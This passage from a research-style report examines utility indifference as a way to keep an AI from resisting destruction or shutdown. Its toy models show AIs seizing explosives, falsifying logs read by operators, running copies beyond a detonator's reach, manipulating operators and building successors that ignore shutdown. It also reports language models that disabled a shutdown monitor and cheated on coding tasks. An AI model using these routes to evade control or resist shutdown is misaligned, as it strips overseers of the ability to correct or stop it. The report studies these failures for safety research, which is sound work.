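A commenter on that post asked how one method could be safe and the other dangerous if they always led to the same behaviour. Armstrong admitted that he had favoured changing the utilities partly because every false-belief proposal he had heard of seemed to fail. He suggested that changing one probability means adjusting all the related ones, while changing a utility leaves the AI's beliefs consistent, but said he would think more about it. The commenter answered that increasing the probability of every world in which X is true adjusts the related probabilities automatically.

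Changing an AI's beliefs and changing its utilities can lead to different behaviour if the AI keeps learning. An AI that starts out believing a fair coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads will move towards one half as it studies the coin. If instead clips count double when the coin lands heads, the AI will keep acting as if heads were twice as likely, however much it learns. This difference doesn't give Armstrong a reason to change the utilities in the detonator case, because the false belief there would be a probability of exactly zero, which an ideal reasoner never revises. The case for changing the utilities there depends on how a real AI, with imperfect reasoning, would treat a belief that contradicts everything it observes.

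The equivalence also holds in only one direction. As another commenter on *Utility vs Probability* pointed out, not every change of utility has a matching change of belief. A new utility function can make plan B better than plan A in a particular world, but new beliefs can only change how much that world counts.

### The lottery objection

A more serious challenge came from a reader who thought that the AI could use its indifference to make itself lucky. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 99% chance of losing, which is worth −1, and a 1% chance of winning, which is worth 99. On average it is worth 0, the same as not playing. The AI buys a ticket and commits itself to dying if it loses. In nearly all the worlds where it survives, it has won, so if death is worth as much as survival, death is also worth about 99. The plan then looks as good as a certain win, and an AI that reasoned like this would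 make many strange and destructive bets.

Armstrong answered that the AI is indifferent to the result of X, not to death in general. After losing the lottery, the most it can do is have the explosives triggered. Whether X then comes out as 1 or 0, it has already lost. The worlds in which it loses and explodes share a history only with those in which it loses and the explosives fail, so they are worth −1. The plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, no better than not playing.

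Armstrong's report groups worlds by what has happened in them, whether or not the AI has noticed. The reader had also tried a version in which the AI built a helper to play the lottery and attack the AI if the ticket lost, while the AI closed its eyes and ears. The reader thought winning and losing would then belong to the same history, because the AI would observe nothing before X. The reader later accepted the report's grouping and withdrew the objection, explaining that part of the confusion came from thinking the definition was about what the AI could observe.

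The trick does work against some other designs. Arbital's entry describes an AI that plans as if there were a fixed 25% chance of someone pressing its shutdown button. If this AI commits to pressing the button whenever its ticket loses, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins. The AI still assumes a 75% chance that the button stays unpressed, so it plans as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

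### Finding a utility function to edit

All of this requires access to u. The commenter who doubted that a general AI would keep its values in a separable piece of code argued that such code would make the AI unnecessary. If it could calculate how good each outcome was, people could feed it their possible actions and choose the one with the highest score. The commenter concluded that an AI worth building must have its values spread throughout its calculations, with no single place to attach a correction.

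That argument goes too far. A program that scores outcomes still needs something to predict the outcome of each action and to search through an enormous number of actions, which is a large part of what an AI is for. Armstrong's own reply was that the correction is much simpler than u and can be applied without understanding u. The formula for v supports this, since it uses the numbers that u produces and the probabilities of the worlds, but not the reasons behind them.

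This is realistic for a program that plans by searching through possible futures and comparing their scores. A programmer could make it copy the value of the surviving branch to the exploded one wherever X occurs in the search. DeepMind's MuZero has roughly the right structure, since it uses neural networks to predict scores and a separate search procedure to compare moves.

A large language model is much harder to edit in this way. Its weights contain no labelled list of outcomes with a value and a probability for each. Its choices may be consistent enough to describe with a utility function, but that function would only summarise its behaviour, so editing the function wouldn't change the model.

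People could instead try to train a model to be indifferent. Arbital's entry describes later work by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on simple programs that learn from rewards. SARSA, a standard program of this kind, learns from the rewards it actually receives, so it may learn to avoid situations where people tend to interrupt it. With a small change to its learning rule, it treats an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected from carrying on. This is much like replacing U(E1) with U(E0), but in the learning rule instead of the utility function. According to the entry, the method is easy to apply only because these programs don't really understand interruption, whereas a more general AI would.

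Training would also be unlikely to make the AI value an explosion exactly as much as control, and there is little room for error if the AI is very capable. In Armstrong's toy model, such an AI has a 99% chance of taking over by open defection and a 98% chance by seizing the explosives first. If the explosives almost always work and the AI values an explosion at 98% of control, open defection is worth 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. Seizure first is worth 0.98, so the AI still seizes the explosives. It leaves them alone only if it values an explosion at more than about 99% of control. The weak AI has a 60% chance of taking over by open defection and a 5% chance by seizure first, so it leaves the explosives alone if it values an explosion at more than about 8% of control.

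## What does indifference gain, and what does it give up?

An AI that is indifferent to the explosion has no reason to disarm the explosives, so the operator can still destroy it if it defects. But the explosives also don't deter it from defecting. Whether that is a good trade depends on how capable the AI is and how often the operator notices a defection.

### An AI that ignores working explosives

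The table compares how an ordinary AI and an indifferent one value each plan in Armstrong's model, assuming the operator always notices an open defection and the explosives work 99.9% of the time.

| Plan | Value to an ordinary AI | Value to an indifferent AI | Actual chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b | b | 0 |
| Open defection | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Seizure first | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98% |

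If the ordinary AI defects, it picks the plan that succeeds 98% of the time. The indifferent AI picks the one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, because it values an explosion as much as the control it would have had if the explosives had failed.

The margin can be very small. In an online exchange, Armstrong described a paper-clip AI that can make 1,000 clips by misbehaving before its operators set off the explosives. If the explosives fail, it will make 2 more. If it behaves, it will make 1,001. It can also remove the explosives before it misbehaves, with an even chance of losing one clip. To an indifferent AI, misbehaving openly is worth 1,002 clips, removing the explosives first is worth 1,001.5, and behaving is worth 1,001, so it misbehaves openly. To an ordinary AI, misbehaving openly is worth only about 1,000, so it removes the explosives first.

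Armstrong suggested that such an AI would treat the detonator like an inert lump. The AI might go after nuclear missiles or the president, but the man in the shed with the explosives would be a low priority, perhaps low enough for him to react in time. However, the AI would also have no reason to protect the detonator, and would strip the copper from its wiring if that would make one more paper clip.

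Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief", meaning that the agent acts as if an event could never happen, although it knows it could.

Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks 1% of the guests, corrects the robot's mistakes and penalises it for them. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because this earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.5 if it judges guests' ages as well as it can. If only checked guests count towards its reward, it gives wristbands only to those it believes are adults. It knows that 99% of guests go unchecked, but acts as if the human checked them all.

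An indifferent AI can know that the explosives almost always work and still plan as if they were duds. It could give an engineer an accurate estimate of their reliability, unlike an AI that actually believed they were duds.

### Losing the threat

In the 2010 discussion of his report, Armstrong accepted that an indifferent AI is more likely to do things that make the operator press the button, because it no longer has a reason to avoid a press. In the toy model, an indifferent AI defects if b is below q0, as it would if there were no explosives. Losing the deterrent matters little for the AI in Armstrong's model, which the threat would rarely have deterred, but it matters a lot for the weak AI from the earlier examples (q0 = 0.6, q1 = 0.05).

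This report's own calculation compares the overall chance of a takeover under the two arrangements. It assumes that b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that b is below 0.98, for example, is 98%. The chance of a takeover is the chance that the AI decides to defect multiplied by the chance that its plan succeeds.

Under the threat, the AI's best plan for defecting is worth the larger of q1 and q0(1 − pd). This value is also the plan's chance of success, because control is worth 1 and every other outcome of defecting is worth 0. The AI defects if b is below this value, so the chance of a takeover is the value squared. Under indifference, the AI defects openly if b is below q0 and succeeds with probability q0(1 − pd), so the chance of a takeover is q0²(1 − pd). The table uses p = 0.999.

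| AI | Operator notices | Takeover under threat | Takeover under indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's model | Always | 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.1% |
| Armstrong's model | 90% of the time | 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.101 = 9.9% |
| Weak | Always | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.04% |
| Weak | 90% of the time | 0.061 × 0.061 = 0.4% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.101 = 3.6% |

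Indifference works far better than the threat for the AI in Armstrong's model, even if the operator misses one defection in ten. For the weak AI, it works better only if the operator catches almost every defection. Under the threat, the weak AI would cooperate about 94% of the time or more, so the operator would have few defections to miss. Without the threat, it defects 60% of the time, and people depend on the operator to catch it.

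More generally, indifference leads to fewer takeovers if the chance that the operator and explosives fail to stop an open defection, 1 − pd, is less than (q1/q0)². For the AI in Armstrong's model, they need to stop only about 2% of open defections. For an intermediate AI with a q0 of 0.9 and a q1 of 0.7, they need to stop about 40%, and for the weak AI, 99.4%.

If people threatened an ordinary AI while it was weak and planned to make it indifferent once it was strong, the AI would have a reason to resist the change, which could reduce its chance of taking over from 98% to 0.1%. Armstrong said that people should ideally make the AI indifferent from the start, so that it never has cause to fear the change.

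The comparison also depends on the value assumed for b. If b is almost 0, the weak AI defects under either arrangement, so the threat has no advantage. With a perfectly attentive operator, the chance of a takeover is then 5% under the threat and 0.06% under indifference. If b is 0.3, the weak AI always cooperates under the threat and always defects under indifference.

People also lose the AI's work more often under indifference. If the operator always notices, the weak AI cooperates 95% of the time under the threat but only 40% of the time under indifference, where the operator blows it up 36% of the time. But an indifferent AI's cooperation is more informative, because the explosives can't be the reason for it, as they may be for a threatened AI.

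### A second batch of explosives

To keep the threat as well, Armstrong suggested adding a second batch of explosives that the AI is not indifferent to, and keeping the two batches as separate as possible. The second batch would deter the AI, and the first would stop it if it defected anyway.

In the toy model this works very well. An AI that wants to defect now has to seize the second batch first, so it defects only if b is below q1. After seizing the second batch, it still faces the first, which it ignores. If the first operator always notices, the chance of a takeover is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.1%, for the AI in Armstrong's model and 0.00025% for the weak one. The weak AI is also safer this way if each operator independently misses one defection in ten. It would then rather defect openly and hope the second operator misses it, but the chance of a takeover is about 0.04%, compared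 with 0.4% under the threat alone and 3.6% under indifference alone.

An attack on the second batch could even help the first operator by giving a clear warning of defection.

All of this fails if one person operates both batches. The easiest way to seize the second batch may be to deceive that person or lock them out, which would disable the first batch too. The AI wouldn't be trying to protect itself from the first batch, but it would make no effort to leave it working. If it always attacked the shared operator, the chance of a takeover in Armstrong's model would return to 96%. If it did so half the time, and otherwise attacked only the second batch's explosives, the chance would be about 48%.

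Hiring a second operator doesn't fully solve this, because both operators may rely on the same information. If they read the same logs, an AI that falsifies the logs to fool one operator also fools the other. The second batch gives the AI a reason to do that. The operators would need different sources of information as well as different rooms, and the AI would have to be able to attack the second operator while leaving the first operator's sources intact.

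### Provoking an explosion

Under Armstrong's formula, an explosion is worth no more to the AI than surviving it would be, so the AI can't gain by provoking one just because that is easier than doing its job. One reader still worried that an AI choosing at random between equally good options might have a 50% chance of provoking an explosion at every decision, and would probably not last long. But provoking an explosion usually takes time or effort that the AI could spend on its work, so the two options are rarely exactly equal.

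The danger is greater if people have to estimate the value of an explosion. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, proves that an AI has a reason to get its shutdown button pressed if shutdown is worth too much to it. If it can't press the button itself, it might deliberately do harm to make people press it. Suppose an AI expects 1,000 clips from working and can provoke the operator into blowing it up by losing 10 clips. If people have given an explosion a fixed value of 1,020 clips, which is 2% too high, provoking the operator is worth 1,010 clips, so the AI does it. The easier the operator is to provoke, the more accurate the value has to be.

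Armstrong's formula avoids this error, but Soares and colleagues point out that it still makes the AI act as if it had incorrect beliefs, and so take bad gambles. Suppose a paper-clip AI expects to make 1,000 clips, has 100 in its warehouse, and would lose nothing from a press if the explosives failed. A dealer offers to give it 500 clips if the operator presses the button and the explosives fail, in exchange for the warehouse if they go off. The AI plans as if they will fail, so it values a press at 1,500 clips, takes the bet, and tries to get the button pressed. It does this even if the explosives fail only once in a million times, in which case a press almost certainly gives the dealer the 100 clips.

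Armstrong allowed for a similar case when he said the AI would never actively want to push the detonator unless it had another reason, such as a promise to donate a dollar if it did. The bet is more worrying than a donation because the person offering it expects to profit. The bet leaves the AI indifferent to whether the explosives work, but it gives the AI a reason to provoke its operator, and the provocation could be harmful.

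### Other countermeasures

The AI is indifferent only to the explosives, and people may have other ways to stop it. A reader of Armstrong's post therefore expected the AI to keep looking cooperative and to defect only when it was almost certain to survive everything people could do. Until then, it would avoid alarming the observer, who might call the power plant or have another button the AI didn't know about. The reader thought ignoring the explosives would make little difference to the outcome. Armstrong replied that it might make some difference, because the AI might deal with all the other countermeasures first, which would give people time.

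The toy model supports Armstrong's reply, but only up to a point. If hiding reduces the operator's chance of noticing a defection to 50%, the AI in the model takes over 49% of the time under indifference, compared with 96% under the threat. Indifference loses its advantage only if the operator notices about 2% of defections or fewer. An ordinary operator should easily notice more than that, but an extremely intelligent AI with a good reason to hide might keep detection that low.

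People could also make the AI indifferent to the other countermeasures by giving each one its own random event. But they would have to do this in advance, so they couldn't include a countermeasure they thought of only when they needed it.

Another reader worried that indifference would make the AI careless. To make people feel safer, it might give everyone a button that could kill it, assuming that none would work, and somebody would be bound to press one. Armstrong answered that the AI would be indifferent only to a particular quantum event in a particular device. It would expect any other button to work, so it would have the usual reasons not to hand them out.

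The reader then pointed out that the AI might move its computer away from the explosives, or upload itself to the internet to get more computing power. Such specific indifference does create this problem, because it removes the AI's motive to escape the explosives but not its other motives for moving. An AI that would gain a single paper clip by moving to a faster computer would move, and it wouldn't count the loss of the explosives against the plan. The operator would have to treat any attempt to move as a defection and press the button before it succeeded.

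### Stopping in the middle of something

Blowing up an indifferent AI could itself cause a disaster. One reader noted that it might start flying aircraft or running nuclear plants even when it knew people were about to destroy it. Armstrong replied that this was still better than letting it take over, and the reader agreed.

An ordinary AI would have some reason to prepare for its own destruction. Suppose one runs a factory and has a 5% chance of being blown up by mistake. It values the damage its sudden loss would cause at 1,000 units, and the resources needed for a backup controller that would prevent the damage at 10. The backup would prevent 50 units of damage on average, so the AI installs it. An indifferent AI plans as if the explosives will fail, so it would see the backup as a waste of 10 units.

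Soares and colleagues raise a related difficulty with shutting down an AI while it is constructing a building. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the AI must stay active for hours or days. An explosion can only stop the AI immediately, and an AI that acts as if no explosion will come has no reason to arrange its work so that someone could stop it safely. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise distinguish indifference from corrigibility, in which an AI actively helps people to correct it.

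Another reader expected the AI to spread into people's phones and cars. The operator would then have to choose between overlooking small defections and switching off technology that society depended on. The reader thought people couldn't let such an AI control an unstable nuclear reactor, because pressing the button would become too dangerous. Armstrong agreed and said indifference was "nothing like a complete solution".

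An operator who is afraid to press the button won't stop a defection, even after noticing it. This matters more under indifference, which relies entirely on the operator to stop a defection. People could also safely use an indifferent AI only in jobs it could suddenly leave, unless they paid for a backup themselves.

### An oracle that ignores its readers

Armstrong expected people to use indifference in subtler ways than with explosives. His main example was an oracle AI that doesn't care whether anyone reads its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed this idea into the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

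A machine occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Because only hidden answers can be rewarded, the oracle answers every question as if nobody will read the answer, and it can't increase its reward by persuading a reader to let it out of its box.

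If the question has a numerical answer F and the oracle answers o, the reward for a hidden answer could be −(F − o)². The oracle then maximizes its expected reward by giving the expected value of F in a world where its answer stays hidden. Its answer can't affect F in that world, so it has no incentive to give a self-fulfilling answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on the oracle's predictions. If nobody read the predictions, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If people read a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would have made unread, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6.

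An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read could do better by predicting 10.5, because the company's profit would then be 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5, which is exactly 10.5. The prediction would be accurate only because it had raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict the profits that companies would make if nobody read its answers. Its error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on the answers people read did not. The drawback of indifference here is that the oracle leaves out the effects of its own answers, even when people would like to know them.

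Sometimes people want an AI to reason about a world that differs from the real one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks. A useful warning leads people to prevent the harm, which makes the prediction false, so an oracle rewarded for being right would have a reason to avoid giving one. A counterfactual oracle would describe what would happen if nobody received the warning.

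Indifference helps more with the oracle than with the explosives. The AI in the detonator scenario still wants to take over and only stops taking one precaution, so an operator must catch it. The oracle loses its motive to manipulate its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by diagramming the oracle's incentives as a network of causes. The actual world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

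The design has its own weak points. The oracle must not be able to manipulate the machine that checks the hidden answers, and the machine must have a way to check them. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work and the answer stays hidden, they still have to test the treatment, or the oracle has no incentive to answer well. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has disappeared. The first might expect them to read the second's answer, and would then predict a world in which people had acted on an oracle's advice.

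An oracle that has to learn from its hidden answers also needs many questions. If it hid 1% of its answers, it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people could read all of them.

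## Does indifference survive when the AI can build successors or influence the operator?

The case for indifference so far depends on the AI working alone and keeping the utility function its makers gave it. A capable AI might create a successor, either by rewriting its own code or by building other AIs to help it. A successor that isn't indifferent to the explosives may disarm them, and the explosives can't destroy one that runs in another building. They also depend on an operator's judgement, which the AI may influence, intentionally or not.

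### Changing its own utility function

An AI that can redesign itself will adopt a new utility function if it expects the change to serve its present one. In a short section of his 2010 report, Armstrong asked whether an indifferent AI would have a reason to drop its indifference.

Armstrong treats the correction as a filter, F, which turns the original utility function u into the indifferent one, v. Applying the filter again changes nothing, F(v) = v, because v already assigns both results of X equal value. He says it "feels evident" that an AI with such a utility function would replace that function only with another that is also indifferent to X.

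In the toy model, the AI has only a weak reason to build the filter into its successor. An indifferent successor can defect openly, which is worth 0.99 to the AI, while a successor without the filter would seize the explosives first, which is worth 0.98. The AI would therefore leave the filter out if doing so gained it more than about 1% of the value of control, perhaps by making the code faster. A defecting successor's chance of taking over would then be 98% instead of 0.1%.

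Armstrong himself mentions one exception, in which another agent swears to blow up any AI with an indifferent utility function. In the toy model, even a 2% chance of this would make the AI give up its indifference, because 0.99 × 0.98 is about 0.97.

The AI might also raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens. The filter doesn't affect those worlds, so the new utility function would still pass a test for indifference. But X happens only if the operator presses the button, so an AI that came to value an uninterrupted takeover ten times as highly would have a much stronger reason to keep the operator from pressing it.

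Armstrong therefore warns that indifference won't automatically last. He suggests keeping the filter in one central place in the code, where people can easily check it and the AI would have difficulty removing it unnoticed. That would help with changes to the AI's own code, but not with a separate program that the AI writes for another computer.

### A button that the AI has to obey

Explosives work whether or not the AI cooperates, but a shutdown button may only send a signal, and the AI then has to stop itself and everything it has set going. Soares and colleagues studied indifference in this harder case. They wanted an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its work.

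Their model has three steps. The AI acts, people either press the button or don't, and the AI sees which and acts again. One utility function, U_N, covers normal work, and another, U_S, rewards a safe shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the AI's utility is U_N. If somebody does, it is U_S + f, where

f = (expected U_N without a press) − (expected U_S after a press).

The AI calculates f separately for each first action it could take. The first part of f compensates the AI for the work it can no longer do after a press, and the second part cancels whatever it expects from shutdown, good or bad, so a press is worth exactly as much to the AI as no press.

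This achieves part of what Soares and colleagues wanted. After a press, f is fixed, so the AI can only do better by increasing U_S, and it shuts down. Before a press, it behaves exactly like an AI that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button, so it doesn't prepare for a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke later described this as a "seamless transition" between two goals, in which the agent acts as if it didn't expect the change.

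### Machines that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that has to write the software for its heavy machinery before starting a construction project. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra work. The table adds illustrative numbers.

| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
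| Shutdown, if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Shutdown plus correction | 99 | 100 |

The AI prefers the machines that don't stop because they are worth 100 to it with or without a press. These machines would make a shutdown disastrous, but the correction grows by the same amount as the damage. Soares and colleagues proved that the AI makes this choice however small the saving and however great the harm. The machines count as successors here, and the AI won't give up anything to make them obey.

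Arbital's entry on utility indifference traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S, which rewards the AI for making shutdown worse. The entry credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The AI could instead recalculate f as it goes along, without counting on future corrections when it plans. But it would then disapprove of the values of f that its future versions used, and so have a reason to change them.

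It's hard to say what the AI should do instead. If it must work exactly like an AI that expects no shutdown, it can't put effort into preparing for one. But an AI that must preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else may use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues note that a version of indifference Armstrong was about to publish avoids the failure with successors.

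People could also penalize the AI for building successors that don't obey. Soares and colleagues expect this to fail, because the AI would still benefit from such a successor and would look for something that does the same job without meeting the penalty's definition of one. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an AI that has no reason to look for loopholes.

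### Using the button to escape bad luck

The same AI may want someone to press its button at particular times. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The AI could instead build a tiny arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the outcome without a press is worth 10. Because the AI values a press as much as no press, it values the whole plan at 10 and builds the arm.

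An AI that can't reach its shutdown button could provoke people into pressing it after bad luck. It may also want to keep them from pressing it after good luck. If it expected its programmers to shut it down after a great success, it would have a reason to change them so they wouldn't.

Armstrong's 2010 formula and Soares and colleagues' correction both leave the AI with some reason to influence the operator. Armstrong's formula avoids the trick with the coin for the same reason that it defeats the lottery objection, but the AI can still care whether the operator presses the button. Soares and colleagues' correction removes this general preference about a press, but it makes a press useful for escaping bad luck.

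### When avoiding the button pays

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested indifference on an AI that learns what a human wants from the human's instructions. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's error has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function and, independently, a 50% chance that one of the available actions would be disastrous. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the faulty AI will choose the disastrous action if it can, which loses the human 50 units. These cases alone lower the human's average result by 2.5 units.

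The human can order a shutdown only when the AI reaches a certain state, and the AI always obeys the order. It receives as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing from that state. Carey calls this a very naive version of indifference.

Whether indifference works depends on whether the AI loses or gains by avoiding the state where the human could stop it. If the AI loses a trivial amount by avoiding that state, it doesn't avoid it. The human can then get 1 unit when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. If the AI gains a trivial amount, the faulty AI never enters the state. The human can't get more than about 2 units in any of the other cases, so the average is at best 0.95 × 2 − 2.5, or −0.6.

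Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small cost, because the AI might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power. The same weakness would lead Armstrong's AI to strip the copper from the detonator's wiring. The example also applies to successors, because instead of bypassing the state, the AI could remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, which amounts to building a successor without them.

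A more exact balance wouldn't solve the problem. If the AI were always exactly indifferent between the two routes, nothing would determine which one it took. It could let the human break ties, but it would then have to ask about every choice that might affect the chance of a shutdown, and would lose most of its independence. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify, together with "some small incentive" for the AI to keep it, which indifference doesn't provide.

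### An obedient AI with an inattentive operator

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what else must be true for indifference to be safe. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might open a new window after a user tells it to stop. It might also obey requests to stop, but steer the conversation so that the user never makes one.

An AI that people can safely instruct to shut down must therefore meet three requirements. It must be obedient, meaning that it and all its successors shut down when the operator asks. It must keep the operator vigilant, so that they ask for a shutdown whenever that would be better than letting the AI continue, given what they can observe and what the AI will actually do. It must be cautious, so that a shutdown at that point would do no harm on average. Without caution, the AI could escape shutdown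 by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt proved that an AI that meets all three requirements leaves people no worse off on average than a neutral outcome would.

An indifferent AI chooses its plan as if no shutdown request will come. Carey and Everitt proved that it meets a weaker version of the requirements under four conditions:

- Any plan it might choose in this way keeps the operator vigilant.
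- Any such plan also leaves it able to shut down everything, including its successors.
- Whatever it does, there is some chance that the operator will ask for a shutdown and some chance that they won't.
- Whatever it does, a shutdown would do no harm on average.

These conditions assume much of what people would want indifference to provide. The construction machinery violates the second condition, since an AI can't stop machines that it has built to ignore the button. An AI that runs a power grid with no backup would probably violate the fourth. The proof shows that indifference is safe if the AI's ordinary work leaves the operator alert and the successors obedient, but indifference doesn't make this likely.

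Another weakness is that the guarantee covers only requests the operator would actually make. If an operator only ever shuts an AI down in the evening, an AI that obeys in the evening but would ignore a request at noon still satisfies the guarantee. If the operator's needs change and they ask it to stop at noon, it keeps running. Carey and Everitt proved that for people to keep control when their wishes change, the AI must be one that would obey in every situation, and the operator must stay vigilant.

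They also give an example in which an indifferent AI harms its operator without disobeying. The operator has an even chance of preferring that the AI shut down. Left alone, the operator asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one, but manipulation may stop them from asking. Manipulation raises the AI's normal reward, even if only slightly, so the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. If the operator wanted a shutdown but didn't ask for it, they lose 4 units. Their average result is −1/4, whereas shutting the AI down would have given them 0. The AI manipulates the operator only to raise its normal reward, and the missing shutdown request is a side effect.

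### What this means for the detonator

The explosives make obedience easier to enforce because they destroy the AI whether or not it has prepared for a shutdown. Armstrong's AI can't ignore them at one time and respect them later. But they can enforce obedience only on whatever is within reach of the blast, and only if they still work and the operator presses the button.

Successors are the most serious gap in indifference. Suppose the AI in Armstrong's model could run a copy of itself in another building, which would produce one extra paper clip. An indifferent AI would run the copy for the extra clip and give no weight to the fact that the copy could survive the explosion. If the two then defected, the operator could destroy the original, but the copy might have up to a 99% chance of taking over, compared with a 0.1% chance of a takeover if there were no copy.

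The operator's attention can decline in a similar way. An AI might start summarising its own logs because that saves everyone time. If the operator then notices only half of open defections instead of all of them, a defection's chance of success rises from 0.1% to about 50%. The AI need not plan this, and it would see no reason to prevent it. It might even have some reason to encourage the decline, because a press could alarm the operator even if the explosives failed.

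Indifference is still an improvement on a threat, because a threatened AI would attack the switch, the operator or both on purpose. Indifference removes the AI's motive to disable the explosives, but doesn't give it a motive to maintain them, keep the operator alert or build obedient successors. People would have to do all of that themselves, and the AI would undo their work whenever it gained even slightly from doing so.

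### Attempts at repair

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists designing a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved problem, but researchers have repaired parts of the original idea. Meeting Soares and colleagues' corrigibility requirements may not be enough, because *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes an agent that provably meets them all but in one case is still less corrigible than people would like.

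Causal indifference, one of the earlier repairs, makes the AI prepare for a shutdown without trying to influence whether one happens. The AI imagines one world in which someone intervenes to press the button and another in which someone intervenes to leave it unpressed, then adds its plan's scores in the two. In the construction example, machines that stop score 99 + 0 = 99 and machines that don't score 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the AI builds machines that stop. Carey and Everitt found that causal indifference can provide the full guarantee under weaker conditions, because the AI has to be able to obey, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it happening to preserve that ability. In their example, the AI still manipulates the operator, for the same reason as before.

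Indifference can also give the AI odd beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions and behaviour, as Jessica Taylor points out in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). In the imagined worlds the AI uses for planning, the state of the button no longer depends on what anyone wants. The AI may therefore plan for people who want to press the button, find that it won't go down, and turn to bombs. People could be told never to use bombs in that situation, but Taylor considers this remedy brittle and unrealistic.

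*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead lets the AI freely refuse a shutdown or a change of goal. For each action, the AI receives the reward it predicts would follow if it refused all such changes, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them. Suppose that going straight to a target is worth 10 if the AI refuses to shut down, and that a detour to disable the shutdown signal first would reduce this to 9. Going straight there while accepting shutdown earns 10 plus the bonus, so the AI does that. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses the action and doesn't care about later rewards, so it gains nothing by staying on.

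Hudson extends this to successors by also letting the AI refuse changes on their behalf when it predicts the reward. An obedient successor then looks as useful as a disobedient one. The AI might still build a disobedient successor for some other reason, so Hudson adds a penalty larger than any possible gain to discourage it. Soares and colleagues rejected a similar penalty, but their objection has less force here because the AI no longer benefits from the disobedience itself. It would still have a reason to look for loopholes if disobedient successors were easier to build, like the construction machines. Hudson assumes that people know exactly which actions create such successors, and suggests that for now they could count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

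The problem Carey raised about small gains also remains. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the AI from blocking shutdown when doing so leaves it no worse off, so people must make sure that interfering with the shutdown channel always leaves the AI at least slightly worse off. The AI may also block shutdown as a side effect of doing something else.

Hudson tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass and they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 90% of cases. Like Armstrong's indifferent AI, they kept misbehaving but stopped interfering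 with the safeguard, so people still needed the monitor to catch them. The models built no successors in this experiment.

People might try to inspect each successor before letting it run. Nayebi (2025) proved in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof uses an agent that runs some computer program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. A procedure that could always predict the misbehaviour could also predict whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This doesn't rule out checking a particular design that people have kept simple, as Armstrong suggested for the filter. In Nayebi's own design, every new agent inherits its parent's values exactly, though the proof that people benefit still assumes a vigilant human.

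Nayebi also showed that people can efficiently check whether an agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps. A 1,000-step check would catch a successor that disables the detonator immediately, but would miss one that waits until step 1,001.

Testing the original AI reveals little about what its successors will do. The shutdown experiments on current language models mostly measured whether a single model would stop. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that limited tests of individual agents can't establish that people can correct a whole system of them. A suitable test would use agents that create successors and check whether a shutdown order also reaches those successors.

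## How do other ways of making an AI accept destruction compare?

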